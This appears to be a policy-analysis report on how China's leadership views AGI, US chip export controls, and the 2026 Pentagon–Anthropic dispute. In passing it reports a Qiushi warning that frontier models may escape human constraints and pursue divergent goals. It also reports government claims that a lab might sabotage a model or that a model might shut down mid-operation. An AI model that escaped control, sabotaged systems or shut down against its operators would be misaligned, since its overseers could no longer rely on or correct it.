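Several specialists think China's leadership does not expect AGI soon. Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology policy, wrote in his newsletter post *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Beijing does not seem to care about racing to AGI. He contrasted this with a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, where officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would overturn the balance of power. His Brookings piece *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire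 China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

The sceptics' main evidence is that China has no central AGI project. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk puts this at about $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, new materials and other areas. The American Stargate project alone intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing. A shortage of advanced chips could explain some of the difference. But by one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, and its companies and local governments scattered them over small clusters, many of them underused. If the leadership had expected AGI within a few years, it would have had a strong reason to concentrate them in large clusters.

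The 2026 Five-Year Plan gives central planners more control over where computing centres go. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* explains this as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money on data centres that nobody needs, a reason unrelated to AGI.

China's lack of an AGI project is weaker evidence of doubt about AGI than it looks. Chinese leaders might think AGI is likely but not yet have made it a priority, just as Stalin's bomb project stayed small for years after he began to take the weapon seriously.

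The Jamestown Foundation argues the opposite, that the Party treats AGI as attainable and sees frontier research and diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, as supporting each other. It cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national ministries have backed since 2020; programmes in Anhui and Shanghai that use the term; and Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. CSET agrees that China is pursuing both frontier research and diffusion, and adds that China is backing several routes to AGI at once, including brain-inspired systems and brain-computer interfaces as well as large language models.

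This evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state are paying for research they call AGI, but not that they expect AGI by a particular date. Xi could have used the same phrase about any technology he wanted China to lead in, and a provincial government may fund an AGI competition because the label attracts companies. Several of the local programmes were mainly about applications. The two camps are partly answering different questions, since a government can pursue AGI as a long-term goal without expecting it this decade. Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" allows for both.

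### AGI with a body

Many Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how AGI will come about. Qian finds that researchers in China more often expect human-level intelligence to require a body, while the dominant theory at the leading American labs is recursive self-improvement. In that theory, AI systems become good enough at coding and research to build their own successors, and progress then accelerates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set 2028 as the target for a fully automated system of this kind.

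Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, describes the process as a loop. Developers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images and predict how the physical world will respond to an action. They then give it hands and feet. The machine acts, receives the results as a training signal, and adjusts its model. Zhang Bo, who pioneered this research at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, expects three stages, in which AI learns first from people, then from virtual environments and finally from the physical world. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, explains the last stage by saying that a model trained only on existing data can't get far beyond what people have already expressed. Chinese local governments have paid for robot training camps where hundreds of machines collect data as they practise everyday tasks.

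A loop that runs through factories and streets is much slower than one that runs inside a data centre. It also suits China, which has a large robotics industry and too few advanced chips, and Qian suspects this helped make the theory popular. She notes that the Americans' theory is just as convenient for them, because they have plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

The theory has reached the top leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session, which Xi chaired. According to Qian, Zheng thinks an AGI must be able to sense its surroundings, including human society, and adjust its behaviour to them, as well as handle data. The Five-Year Plan lists "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, in the same sentence as AGI. A leader who learned about AGI from Zheng could want it badly and still have technical reasons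 to think Altman's date is far too early.

Embodied AI also explains some of the disagreement between the two camps. When a Chinese city fills its factories with robots, Chan counts it as adoption. CSET thinks it may also be AGI research, because many Chinese scientists expect an early form of AGI to emerge from machines that learn in the real world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes China's leading state-funded institutes exploring this route. Qian thinks the scientists have AGI in mind but that the officials who fund them are probably worried about low birth rates and a shrinking workforce. If she is right, the spending is weak evidence of what the leadership expects.

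Chinese labs are also doing work that Americans would call recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the American term, and the institute presented its work as a contribution to AI Plus, so counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents is a poor way to measure Chinese ambition.

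### A priority for Beijing, hype from America

In early 2025 ChinaTalk judged that AI was only one of many technologies the Chinese government cared about. By September 2026 Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the leadership cared about AI far more than any other technology. But he told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders have not started from the conclusion that AGI is approaching. If ChinaTalk and Sheehan are both right, AI became a higher priority for Beijing without a matching change in what the leadership expected from it.

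In June 2026, a Party theory journal published an essay that clearly states both enthusiasm for AI and doubts about AGI. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?"), calls AI a chance that China must seize and expects it to transform industry and science. He also insists that AI is a tool of production, not a mind, and warns that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement. He hopes foreign restrictions will push China to abandon the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, which he calls "violent aesthetics". The editors presented the essay as one of three scholars' views for readers' reference, so it shows what a Party journal would print, not necessarily what Xi thinks.

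Other prominent Chinese figures hold similar views. Qian cites Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, who says China wants AI for practical problems of development while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, she describes finding an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being all about bubbles. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao objected in a Chinese policy journal that a new name would not fix AI's weak effect on productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The foreign ministry was more diplomatic but vague, saying that it attached importance to the new term, according to CNA's *China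 says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

Someone who takes this view would read American talk of imminent superintelligence as a sign that American companies need money and American officials like slogans. Sheehan recalls the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that it would be all over if America lost AI to China. Officials can say such things without committing to anything, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believe. The September order probably made that evidence weaker, because federal documents now use the phrase "super intelligence" for ordinary AI as well.

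Chinese leaders may therefore be sure that AI matters and that Washington wants to stay ahead in it, while doubting that American officials expect decisive AI within a few years. Suppose they put the probability that Washington means to hold China back at 95 per cent, and the probability that senior American officials have such short timelines at 30 per cent. Suppose also that, for each belief, a takeover is four times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a takeover would raise the first probability to about 99 per cent and the second to about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a takeover could change Beijing's belief about American timelines more than its belief about American intentions.

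Nationalizing a US lab might not change Beijing's view of AGI. Chinese officials who think American AI is a bubble could see the takeover as the rescue of a failing company and take it as evidence that they were right.

### Changes since the summer of 2026

Chinese official language about AI risk has become stronger since July 2026, when Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He called for work to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Xinhua's official commentary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI Keep Improving Human Well-Being and Advancing Civilization"), placed the remark within the familiar view that AI is a new engine of growth and should be a trusted tool.

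Observers at the conference came away with different impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and thinks Chinese experts are starting to take loss of control seriously. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. The labs he visited defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Kristy Loke, who studied Xi's speech, thinks his promotion of openness implicitly rejected the idea that a few months' lead at the frontier would be decisive.

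The labs have become more openly ambitious. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. jacquesthibs (2026) surveys recent Chinese statements in *Trump on superintelligence* and reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. DeepSeek is partly state-owned, so officials can easily learn its founder's opinions, but they may not share them.

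On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and others think the journal was giving its own view and not announcing a change of policy.

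If the leadership shares Qing Yuan's view, it already takes very powerful AI more seriously than Yang's essay of five months earlier would suggest, and it would learn less from a takeover about whether such AI is possible. It could still learn what American officials expect and when they expect it. But the *Qiushi* article gives no dates, and its warning takes up a single sentence, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Because rival governments distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends starting with cooperation on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That approach is slow, and a government that expected an intelligence explosion within a year or two would probably want to start elsewhere.

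## US chip export controls since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. The restrictions cost American firms sales in a huge market, so they are the closest thing Beijing has seen to the costly signal that nationalizing an AI lab would send. They probably left Chinese leaders in little doubt that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI. They were much weaker evidence of when American officials expect AI to become decisive, and Washington later made that evidence less clear by letting some chip sales resume.

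### Sullivan's speech and the October 2022 rules

President Biden's national security adviser announced a change of policy three weeks before the rules appeared. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

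The change affects what Beijing could infer about American intentions. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can tolerate a rival's progress as long as it keeps progressing itself, but a government that wants the largest possible lead gains from anything that slows the rival down. In Yarhi-Milo's terms, the old policy fits a status quo state, while the new policy is easier to reconcile with an opportunistic or expansionist state.

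The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rules on 7 October 2022. They covered finished chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives one of the main thresholds for finished chips, a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips. Fast connections matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Selling such a chip to China required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

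BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists separate thresholds for chip factories in China: advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making any of these chips and would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips. The rules took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October.

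The official reason for the controls was military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The State Council had similarly cited foreign plans to justify that plan.

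BIS said it wanted to stop only uses that harmed US security, but a chip that works for hospitals also works for missile designers. BIS complained that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made the two hard to tell apart. Chinese officials could therefore accept the military reason as sincere and still conclude that Washington was willing to hold back the whole Chinese AI industry.

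Whether the controls were a costly signal depends on who bore the costs. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists lost international market share as a possible cost to American firms. In Quek's terms these are mostly installment costs, because the companies lose sales for as long as the government keeps the rules. The government bears them only indirectly and can end them at any time. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, also reduced its losses by making chips for China that fell just below the controls' threshold. It cut the transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the chips as the A800 and H800.

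### Xi's words and China's response

On 6 March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China* reports that in the same remarks he urged private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant. He was describing American policy as a whole, so the chip controls alone don't explain his conclusion.

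Xi may not have changed his mind. *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) describes his bluntness as unusual but notes that his pessimism went back much further. Xi was also explaining recent difficulties to business people, and blaming a foreign campaign against China was more convenient than blaming his own policies. The speech is good evidence of what he wanted Chinese companies to believe, but somewhat weaker evidence that the controls had changed his views.

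Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2022 supports the view that his alarm predated the BIS rules. According to the China Leadership Monitor, it was the first of his reports to give national security its own section. He delivered it nine days after BIS issued the rules, but the Party spends months drafting such reports. Earlier, narrower restrictions had also given Chinese leaders several years to revise their view of Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei and other Chinese companies, and in 2020 extended US controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

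China was pursuing self-reliance in chips before the 2022 controls. In 2014 the government created a national chip fund and set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 added a target for domestic production, usually given as 70 per cent of demand by 2025. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the actual share in 2025 at about 30 per cent.

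The controls seem to have made China try harder to build its own chip industry. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says they galvanized China's central and regional governments and its chip companies into building up domestic chip design and manufacturing. Previously, Chinese customers had bought few of the more advanced domestic chips and tools. The controls gave companies that had been able to buy from Nvidia a reason to accept inferior Chinese chips. In May 2024 the government opened a third phase of the national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the two earlier phases combined.

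Chinese planners also tried to pool computing power. They approved a national network of data-centre hubs in February 2022, eight months before the controls, but pooling became more useful once companies could no longer freely buy the best foreign chips. The 2026 Five-Year Plan continues the effort.

This resembles Deng's response to Reagan more than Stalin's response to Hiroshima, because an American act helped people who already had these goals and wanted more money for them. The larger chip fund shows that self-reliance became more urgent once China could no longer buy the chips, but it doesn't show that Beijing had revised its view of Washington's motives.

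### Tighter rules and resumed sales

In October 2023 BIS closed the gap that Nvidia had used. It began to count a chip's total processing performance, which combines speed and numerical precision, and its performance density, so Nvidia could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek was able to use H800s for its language model. Nvidia responded to the new rule in November with a weaker chip, the H20.

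BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024. It added 140 Chinese entities to its restricted list and imposed the first countrywide limits on sales to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says the aim was to degrade China's AI industry. That is a think tank's description, but a Chinese official would have found little in the rules to contradict it.

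On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule to stop China getting computing power through third countries. It exempted 18 close partners from licensing, capped the computing power that companies could send to most other countries, and kept the presumption that licences for China would be refused. It also restricted Chinese access to the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

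Policy on sales to China then changed several times within a year. The administration first required licences for the H20 and for chip-design software. In July 2025 it dropped the software requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

Washington next allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026. Exporters had to certify that enough chips remained available in the United States, have an American third party test the chips, and check who would use them, including remote users.

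Three days before the H200 policy took effect, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to let the government control remote access to chips. Wise explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not then treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company could rent access abroad to chips it could not buy at home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the vote and the H200 policy together sent "mixed signals".

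The administration restricted remote access to advanced chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. An H200 provides a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. It formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

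Congress wants to go further. In early December 2026 its leaders were preparing to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. As Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
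- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the bills' progress to the scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and suggests that President Trump may have to bargain with Congress over the bills.

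### How settled Beijing's view of American intentions is

By the end of 2024, Chinese leaders had heard Sullivan say that Washington wanted the largest lead it could get, and had seen BIS tighten the controls twice at the expense of American companies. A government indifferent to China's progress in AI would have been very unlikely to do this. If Xi still doubted in 2022 that Washington cared about that progress, the controls should have removed most of his doubt.

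Nationalizing a US lab would probably add little to Beijing's belief that the US is hostile. It would be weaker evidence of hostility than the export controls were, because BIS wrote those rules specifically for China, while a president might seize an American company for purely domestic reasons.

Beijing's view of President Trump may be less settled than its view of Washington in general. He has allowed sales that many in Congress want to stop, and Senate Democrats publicly pressed him on the issue while he was meeting Xi in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). When the three bills first advanced in July, a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The administration was loosening some restrictions at the time (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global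 supply chains*, 2026). A Chinese official could reasonably think that Congress wants to contain China and that the president wants a deal, so a takeover ordered by the president could still be news to that official.

China's reaction to the H20 suggests that the resumed sales did not reassure it much. After Washington approved the chip, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. Suspicion of American motives may explain this, which would fit Yarhi-Milo's finding that hawkish leaders discount even costly reassurance. But the Congressional Research Service thinks Beijing may have been using the concerns to press for better chips, which it could have done whatever it thought of American motives. It also had domestic chipmakers to protect.

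The controls showed that Washington wanted a lead in AI, but they also left unclear whether it would use that lead to deter China, to coerce it or simply to sell more software. Beijing could learn more about those intentions from a takeover, particularly if the armed forces ended up running the lab.

### What chip sales imply about timelines

None of the official reasons for the 2022 controls depended on decisive AI arriving soon. Sullivan talked about technologies that would matter "over the coming decade", and listed biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing. BIS was worried about weapons design and surveillance, which China could pursue with the AI that already existed. The control on model weights came closer to treating frontier models as strategic assets in their own right, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and then repealed it.

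The sales are more revealing about when senior US officials expected decisive AI. A chip delivered in early 2026 can train and run models for several years, so officials who expected decisive AI within a year or two would have expected China to be using those chips when it arrived. They would hardly have approved the sales in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Beijing could therefore take the sales as evidence that the officials who approved them expected decisive AI to take longer.

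Commerce and bargaining could explain the sales. Washington got shipments of rare earth magnets resumed and negotiated a share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia lobbied hard, and in 2025 it got an earlier chip bill removed from the defence act with White House support. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes governments increasingly negotiating over export controls in trade deals, at some risk to the controls' credibility. If the president would have traded chips for magnets whatever he thought about AGI, Beijing can learn almost nothing from the sales about when he expects it.

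Bargaining pressure could weaken the evidence that H200 sales give Beijing about American officials' timelines, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that senior American officials had short timelines. Suppose it also thought that officials with short timelines had a 20 per cent chance of approving the sales, and officials with longer timelines a 60 per cent chance. The sales would then reduce Beijing's estimate from 30 to about 13 per cent. If bargaining pressure raised the chance of approval by officials with short timelines from 20 to 45 per cent, the estimate would fall only to about 24 per cent.

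The reply is strongest for the rare earths. American manufacturers needed the magnets immediately, and a president who expected decisive AI soon might still have given up some older chips to get them. He also withheld the Blackwell line and made exporters certify that American customers had enough H200s, so he may have thought the sales would not endanger the lead. The reply works less well for the common argument that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The benefits of dependence take many years to arrive, so officials who make that argument sincerely probably do not expect the contest to be over by 2028.

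The sales are modest evidence that the president and the advisers who approved them expected longer timelines, but poor evidence of what the intelligence agencies or the labs expected. Officials may also have changed their minds since the sales, which date from 2025 and early 2026. The November rule doesn't settle whether they have, because BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions, and the administration was expecting hard questions from Congress about smuggled chips.

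If Beijing thinks Washington allowed the chip sales because the US will trade security for magnets and revenue, Beijing should also be a little less sure that Washington is determined to hold China back whatever the consequences. Beijing would then learn more about American intentions from a takeover than the controls alone would suggest, because a president can quickly suspend a licensing rule, while a takeover would be hard to reverse once the lab's researchers had left.

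## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Chinese leaders could learn from the chip controls how Washington treats Chinese AI companies, and in 2026 they could also see how it treats an American one that refuses the military's terms. In February the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to supply its technology without restrictions. This is the closest the United States has come to compelling a frontier lab, although officials banned the company instead. Public comments by Chinese officials, scholars and journalists provide some direct evidence of how people in China interpreted the dispute.

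### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because once the military had installed a Claude model, the company could not monitor its use, alter it or shut it down.

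In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance existing law does not address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

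In the same memorandum, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, quotes this line in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* and connects the memorandum with a drive to outpace China. Chinese officials could take the memorandum as a sign of American urgency, but it was about how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, not how soon AI will become decisive.

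Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

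The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that within hours the United States and Israel were bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

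Hegseth based the designation on two laws, a 2010 procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress wrote both to deal with foreign threats. Duffy found only one earlier public use of the 2018 law, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum in which he called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth completed the designation under the 2010 law, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

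### A split between the courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington, because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the federal ban, the order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping the courts out of decisions about how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which quotes their reasoning.

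In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. She concluded that they wanted to make a public example of the company. Government lawyers had by then largely dropped the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and argued instead that it might sabotage a future version. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI suppliers.

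A month later the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

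On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the designation under the 2018 law keeps Anthropic out of military contracts.

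Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act and to exclude it. He never invoked the Act and chose exclusion, which is close to the opposite of a takeover. Officials who believed that Anthropic was about to build decisive AI would have had a strong reason to keep hold of the company, so Beijing could take the ban as evidence that US officials did not believe this in February 2026. The evidence is modest, because Hegseth may have doubted that the Act would survive a court challenge, or may simply have been angry. By April, officials were again discussing cooperation with Anthropic, this time over its new Mythos model.

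### How the commentary reached outsiders

Much of what English-speaking readers know about the Chinese reaction comes from two surveys of the dispute's first weeks. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a handful of news sites, an analysis firm and some social media, without explaining how it chose them. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* draws on articles from social media and from official and semi-official outlets, but doesn't give the number of articles or name most of the writers. Neither survey can show how common a view was in China. ChinaTalk also took a side around the time of its survey, joining a court brief in support of Anthropic on 12 March.

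The commentary falls roughly into three kinds. Some writers thought the dispute confirmed what they already believed about the American state. A smaller number seem to have been surprised that a safety-minded lab was punished for keeping its limits. Others mainly used the episode to make the United States look disorderly or hypocritical. Several writers did more than one of these.

### Confirmation: the state wins

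TMTPost, a commercial business and technology site, put it most bluntly, saying in ChinaTalk's translation that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power" and that the pursuit of AGI has never had a neutral zone. ChinaTalk adds that many Chinese observers think China settled this question long ago, because nobody there had pretended that AI companies could set limits on military use.

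Gao Lingyun said that national security had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests. The Atlantic Council describes Gao as a researcher but does not name an employer, so it is hard to judge how close this opinion is to the state's.

Other commentators in the Atlantic Council's survey took a change in Anthropic's safety policy as proof that state priorities always override company ethics. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause training whenever its models reached certain danger thresholds. This is weak evidence, because the policy dealt with when Anthropic would stop its own work, and the company was refusing the Pentagon's demands that same month.

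Within days of the ultimatum, Chinese specialists were writing about the seizure of an American model. In *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, published on 28 February, Yao and Li (2026) of Fudan, a leading public university in Shanghai, wrote that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to "requisition the model" and modify it for military purposes. That goes further than Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic provide its services without the limits, and the Act no longer includes a power to requisition property. Yao is secretary-general of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). A university centre is closer to the state than a commercial news site, but its scholars do not speak for the government.

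Two government spokespeople came closest to giving an official view of the dispute. One was Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 3 March, she said that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its political and military aims. She was answering a question about reported American plans to probe Chinese power grids with AI, and did not mention Anthropic. Her remark suggests that Beijing, at least in public, already assumed the Pentagon wanted the labs to work for it.

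On 11 March a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance". In the ministry's bilingual text, he also warned that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. Jiang treated the demand as another example of American militarism, alongside the use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, and did not mention Anthropic's refusal.

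Neither remark proves what Chinese leaders privately believe, but both would fit a leadership that felt it had learned little about American intentions.

### Surprise: a lab that could not hold out

The evidence that the dispute surprised people in China is weaker. ChinaTalk believes that many there had looked to the United States as a place where a safety-focused company could resist the state, and that the dispute badly damaged this idea. Its main example is Weijin Research, an independent analysis firm that had thought Anthropic's emphasis on safety gave it a commercial advantage, particularly with government customers. Weijin called the dispute a warning to entrepreneurs and asked whether any technology company was truly safe. But it was quoting Dean Ball, an American commentator who joined the same court brief as ChinaTalk, so the example is as much evidence of an American worry reaching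 Chinese readers as of a Chinese worry.

A Xinzhi Observatory column in Guancha, a nationalist news site based in Shanghai, is better evidence that some Chinese writers did not regard Anthropic as an arm of the state. It argued that Amodei considers any powerful AI dangerous in anyone's hands. The columnist thought this explained why Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of copying its models and refused the US military unlimited use of Claude. Guancha published the column even though Anthropic was very unpopular in China at the time. Anthropic had restricted Chinese-controlled companies' access to its models, and it published the copying accusations in the week of the ultimatum.

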